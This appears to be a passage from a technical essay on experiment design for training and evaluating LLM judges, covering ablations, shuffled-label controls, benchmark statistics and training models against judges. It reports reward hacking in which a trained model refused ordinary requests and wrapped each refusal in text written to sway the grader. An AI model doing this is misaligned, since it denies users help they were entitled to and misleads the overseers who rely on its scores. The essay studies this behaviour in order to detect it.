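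Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes another approach, which is to fine-tune models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt affects their answer. One such cue is a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. When later reinforcement learning rewarded the models for following such cues, they still learned to exploit them, but they almost always acknowledged it. A developer could plant similar cues in a judge's training data, for example by labelling one answer as the work of an expert. This would teach the judge to acknowledge the influence of the planted cues, and the habit may extend to other cues, since Siegel and Turpin tested their models on cues held out from the fine-tuning.

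## How to measure whether step labels or shaped rewards help

StepWiser and RL-TANGO differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of their labels. A better experiment would train several copies of one judge with different rewards and keep everything else the same.

### Five copies of one judge

Suppose a developer is training a 7-billion-parameter judge of mathematics solutions. The judge reads a whole solution, comments on each step, and names the first wrong step or reports that every step is sound. It then says whether the final answer is right and states its confidence in that verdict. All five copies write all of this, so no copy gains from having more room to reason. They differ only in what earns reward:

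| Copy | Verdict on the final answer | First wrong step | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | yes | no | no |
| Step labels | yes | yes | no |
| Shaped reward | yes | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes | yes |
| Control | yes | yes, but with shuffled labels | no |

The reward for confidence is the squared-error term that Damani and colleagues added to the correctness reward. Another developer might test a reward for well-matched reasons instead.

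The judge's verdict on the final answer and its identification of the first wrong step earn separate rewards because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with right final answers, and the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems. If one verdict had to cover both the answer and the steps, a judge would lose its outcome reward for finding such a step.

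All five copies start from the same weights and train on the same solutions, with the same number of samples per prompt and the same number of updates. The developer also has to put equal effort into tuning each copy, since a carefully tuned new method will often beat a baseline run once on default settings.

Suppose the first four copies score 60, 64, 62 and 65 on a test. Step labels add four points without the confidence reward and three points with it. The confidence reward adds two points alone and one when combined with step labels. Without the fourth copy, the developer would not know that the two gains overlap, and might adopt both expecting a six-point gain.

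### Why one copy learns from shuffled labels

A model can improve during training for reasons unrelated to the content of its rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that the model gained 21.4 points on 500 MATH problems, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. The gain largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

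This is odd because a random reward does not depend on the output, so its updates should cancel out on average. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible cause is clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, which may strengthen the model's existing tendencies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

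The model may also have seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of the 500 MATH problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

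Other researchers point to the strength of the model, since random rewards do less damage when most of the outputs are good. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, one saved at the end of pre-training and one slightly later, on the same stored outputs with the same random rewards. Their results still differed, so output quality cannot be the whole explanation.

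All of these experiments trained solvers. But many judges start from Qwen models and read solutions to the same public problems, so a judge's score could rise for similar reasons.

To guard against this, the developer swaps the step labels before training the control copy, exchanging them between solutions that have the same number of steps and the same result, right or wrong, on the final answer. In the pen problem, the solution with an error at step 3 might receive the label "first error at step 1" from another three-step solution. The labels keep their overall pattern but now match the steps beside them only by chance. If errors are equally common at each step, about a third of the labels for three-step solutions will still be right. Longer solutions make a better control because fewer labels match by chance.

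If the control improves as much as the copy with real labels, the content of the labels did not matter. The extra reward may have helped because it varied within groups where every verdict was right. The developer still needs the outcome-only copy, because false labels can make the control worse, and a judge with real labels could then beat the control without being any better than the outcome-only copy.

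A reward for matching human reasons can have a similar control that rewards each judgment for matching the reasons given for a different comparison. Because random rewards affected Qwen and Llama so differently, the whole experiment should be run on at least two model families.

### What else the money could buy

Comparing judges after equal amounts of training leaves out the computation used to label the steps. For the larger StepWiser judge, labelling took about 2,700 processor-hours and training took 960. With the same total processor time, an outcome-only judge could train for nearly four times as long or start from a bigger model.

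The developer could also buy more verdict labels. In mathematics these cost little beyond the computation, because an answer key supplies them. With human graders, the comparison depends on how long each kind of label takes. If an expert needs six minutes to find the first error and two minutes to give a verdict, labeling the steps of 10,000 solutions takes as much time as giving verdicts on 30,000. Lightman and colleagues found step labels better at every dataset size, but they measured size by the number of solutions, not the hours spent labeling.

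A third way to spend the budget is to sample more judgments each time the judge runs. Averaging 32 scores per answer added nearly ten points to the accuracy of J1's largest single-answer judge on PPE Correctness, a bigger gain than most of the rewards in this field have produced. However, extra samples use compute every time the judge runs, while labels are produced only once. Suppose seven extra judgments take ten processor-seconds. The 2,700 processor-hours that StepWiser spent on labels would then cover extra judgments on 972,000 solutions. A reinforcement learning run of 1,200 updates with 1,024 outputs each has about 1.2 million outputs to judge. If labels and extra samples brought the same gain, labels would therefore take less compute for a judge that supplies rewards, and extra samples would take less for one that grades a benchmark once a month.

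Paid labels should also beat the free alternatives. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised judge, trained without step labels, outscored a prompted version of its starting model by 8 points on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 14 points on the OlympiadBench part. A labeled dataset that improves on the starting model by ten points may therefore add very little beyond what unsupervised training can achieve.

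### ProcessBench and its harmonic mean

ProcessBench is the natural main test for the five copies because its labels come from people and mark the first wrong step. It has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each candidate solution, and up to two more read it if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer, and they discarded about 30% of the candidates. At the agreement rates they report, the test required an average of between five and six expert readings per solution kept, including readings of the discarded ones.

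The discarded solutions were presumably harder to judge than the rest, so a judge will probably do worse on ordinary solutions than on ProcessBench.

The score on each of the four problem sets is a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × E × S ÷ (E + S)

E is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the judge locates the first error, and S is the percentage of sound solutions it accepts. A judge with S = 90% and E = 50% scores 64.3, while an ordinary average would give 70. A judge that accepts every solution has S = 100% and E = 0%, so it scores 0, while an ordinary average would give 50.

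F1 does not distinguish a lenient judge from a strict one. Swapping the 90% and the 50% leaves the score at 64.3. In a real case from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the share of errors a judge located in MATH solutions rose from 67.0% to 72.6% over three stages of training with the paper's method, while the share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 91.1% to 82.0%. Its F1 barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0. The stricter judging would affect a solver trained on the judge's rewards, because the judge now withholds reward from twice as many sound solutions. Papers should therefore report E and S alongside F1, as some already do.

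Judges that output a score for each step need a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* chose the cut-off for three of the competing judges that gave the highest F1 on ProcessBench's own MATH problems. This favours those judges on that set, since the cut-off was fitted to its answers. Evaluators should choose the cut-off on a separate set of solutions.

The usual overall score gives the four sets equal weight, although their sizes differ. Omni-MATH has only 241 sound solutions. If a judge accepts half of them, the margin of error on that acceptance rate, which is one of the two parts of the Omni-MATH score, is about six percentage points.

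### Tests that compare answers

Tests such as JudgeBench measure whether a judge prefers the better answer, a task closer to what it does when it supplies rewards. RM-Bench pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies the style of both, so a judge that favours long or heavily formatted text loses points. In the standard form of RewardBench 2, the judge picks the one good answer out of four.

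Random guessing scores 50% when choosing between two responses and 25% when choosing among four. It also scores 25% on pairs under position-consistent accuracy, so a JudgeBench score of 50% can be poor or respectable depending on which accuracy measure the researchers used.

Position-consistent accuracy falls both when a judge prefers the worse answer and when its verdict depends on the order of the answers. Suppose one judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and changes its verdict on 30%. Another is right in both orders on 75% and wrong in both on 25%. Averaged over the two orders, each is right 75% of the time, so they are equally good at telling answers apart, but their position-consistent accuracies are 60% and 75%. Reporting the shares of pairs that are right in both orders, wrong in both, and changed shows whether training improved the judge's discrimination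 or only its consistency. J1's consistency reward, for example, improved only consistency.

None of these tests checks the reasons behind a verdict, and some of them have little room left at the top:

| Test | High score in 2026 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 95.1 | Scalar reward model, 8 billion parameters |
| RewardBench 2 | 89.4 | The same model |
| ProcessBench | 85.2 | TIPS judge that reasons at length, 4 billion parameters |
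| JudgeBench | 82.0 | RationaleRM judge, 30 billion parameters |

These models are small, and the strongest general models of late 2026 may well score higher. RM-Bench is close to saturated. A judge that scores 95% would have to eliminate more than half of its remaining errors to gain three points, and some of those may be labeling errors. ProcessBench can still distinguish between small judges, but it is of little use for comparing frontier models because o1-mini had already scored 87.9 on it in 2024. JudgeBench leaves the most room for higher scores, but it is the smallest of the four.

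### How many test items a comparison needs

A judge that is right on 75% of JudgeBench's 350 pairs has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 350) = 0.045

or 4.5 points in either direction. Many of the gains that papers report on JudgeBench are smaller than this.

Comparing two judges is harder still, because both scores contain chance. Suppose the developer wants an 80% probability of detecting a true difference of three points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each judge takes its own independent sample of questions, each sample needs about

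7.85 × (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,300 items

where 7.85 is the constant for those two probabilities.

Giving both judges the same items reduces this number. An item that both judges get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between them. Only the items on which exactly one judge is right matter. If D is the share of such items, the requirement becomes

7.85 × (D − 0.03²) ÷ 0.03²

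| Items on which exactly one judge is right | Items needed to detect 3 points | Smallest difference that 350 items can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 4.7 points |
| 15% | 1,300 | 5.7 points |
| 20% | 1,740 | 6.6 points |
| 37.5% (errors unrelated) | 3,300 | 9.1 points |

Two copies of one judge usually make many of the same mistakes, so D should be low. Even so, JudgeBench alone is too small to detect a three-point gain.

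The analysis also has to compare the two judges pair by pair. Suppose only judge A is right on 32 of the 350 pairs and only judge B is right on 21, so A leads by 11 pairs, or 3.1 percentage points. If the judges were equally good, each of those 53 pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in six. To repeat this check, other researchers need each judge's verdict on every pair, which most papers do not publish.

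### How many training runs it needs

Adding test items does not reduce the other source of random variation, which is training itself. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different judges, as J1's two equivalent runs showed.

Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. These are the 95% margins of error for the difference between two methods:

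- With three runs of each, it is 3.4 points.
- With five runs of each, it is 2.2 points.
- With ten runs of each, it is 1.4 points.

With a single run of each, the developer cannot even estimate the margin.

The design with four copies makes better use of the runs. Two of the copies learn from true step labels and two learn without step labels, so five runs of each copy give ten runs with labels and ten without. The average effects of the labels and of the confidence reward each have a margin of 1.4 points. The overlap between the two effects has a margin of 2.8 points, so the one-point overlap in the earlier example would be too small to detect. With the control, the experiment takes 25 training runs.

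The developer should choose the main test and the main comparison before seeing any results, because among 20 comparisons with no real effect, an average of one will pass a 5% significance threshold.

### Training a model against each judge

The answers in fixed tests weren't written to get high scores from the judge being tested. Reinforcement learning, however, pushes a model toward whatever answers the judge overrates, so a judge with ordinary test scores can fail badly in training, as the collapse under RRM-32B showed. A better way to measure a judge's value in training is to train the same model against each copy of the judge and have a stronger, separate judge grade the results.

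Liu, Yu and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. It scored answers to everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges. Some judges learned to output only the score. The others, the reasoning judges, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO, receiving a higher reward the closer their scores were to gpt-oss-120b's.

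The team then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 updates, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Grades from gpt-oss-120b as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, score only, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
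| 8B, reasoning, GRPO without imitation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Agreement with the gold standard, measured as Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100, did not predict the outcome of training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet only the models trained against the larger judges showed the usual pattern of reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores rise to the maximum while the gold standard's fall. Making the score-only judges larger delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

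Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that imitated short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, led to more hacking than judges that wrote about 200 tokens, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 did better than both.

### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Those grades alone would lead a developer to conclude, wrongly, that the reasoning judges had solved the problem. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the highly graded Llama model and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and surrounded each refusal with text written to influence the grader. Changing the grading instructions, even to target this trick, did not stop gpt-oss-120b from giving high scores.

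The trick also worked on Arena-Hard v2, which used different requests and had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. A version trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

One likely reason is that the reasoning judges inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses when they learned to imitate its reasoning, so a model that learned to fool them would also fool gpt-oss-120b. This would also explain why models that hacked the judges trained without imitation got low grades from gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same company and may share some of the same weaknesses, so a grader from another company would have been a stricter check.

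Such a test needs long runs. Grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then rapidly, apparently once the model had found its strategy, so a run of 500 updates would have missed the rapid rise. But one full run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 A100 processors, or 7,680 processor-hours, and 25 such runs would take 192,000. A developer might therefore train a model against one typical run of each copy and keep the repeated seeds for the tests that need less computing.

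People should also read a random sample of answers from several points in training, without knowing which judge was used to train the model. Simple counts can help them decide when to read more closely. In this case, the share of harmless requests the model declined would have exposed the problem, however high the grades were. Tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or instructions that a program can verify, provide further evidence because persuasive text can't change their results.

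### Keeping the reward out of the measurement

The gain must be measured with something other than what supplied the reward, because a rise in the rewarded quantity only confirms that the training ran properly. For DeepSeekMath-V2, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the rise in the quality of the model's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.

The rule applies to each of the five copies. If the step labels came from rollouts, the test needs labels from people, because agreement with more rollout labels would show only that the judge had learned them, including their errors. The copies with the confidence reward will probably have a lower calibration error. ProcessBench can separately measure whether they also find more errors, because its score doesn't depend on stated confidence.

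*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls an evaluation circular when its judges come from the same family as those that supplied the reward. A similar problem arises when one model writes the reference explanations for both training and testing, as Gemini 3 Pro did for R-Align.

### Work that is hard to check

Mathematics is convenient for these experiments because experts can agree on where a proof or calculation fails. But developers also want judges for work without an answer key, and gains in mathematics may not carry over. Choosing between proposals for AI safety research is one such task, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a test for it.

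Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored the proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, their preferences agreed with those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. The final test keeps 92 of these preferences, in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five.

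The team puts human accuracy on those 92 pairs at 77%. The best of the models they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the weakest about 41%. Most were within the range that guessing would produce, which for 92 pairs is about 40% to 60%.

Some of the failures occurred because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it did very badly on the other 18. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, but that is only about three pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

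Baig and colleagues give a margin of error of about ten points for each model's score. The true margin may be wider, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals and one unusual proposal can affect up to ten pairs. If two copies of a judge differed on a fifth of the pairs, their accuracies would have to be about 12 points apart for the test to detect the gap reliably. TASTE could therefore show that a reward had made a judge much worse outside mathematics, but it could not rank the five copies.

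The method is useful to anyone building a larger test of this kind. If the team had used the researchers' initial preferences as labels, even a perfect judge would have looked mediocre. Measuring how often independent experts agree shows how much of a judge's apparent error comes from the labels.

Some work is hard to judge in advance, but researchers can measure its results later. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight AI research problems. The model designs experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them. The score depends on the results, so experts do not have to agree about which designs look promising. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human attempts with less than half the computation (95% interval for its advantage, 1.15 to 4.37 times). Researchers could test a judge in the same way by asking it to predict which of two proposed experiments will succeed,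 then running both.
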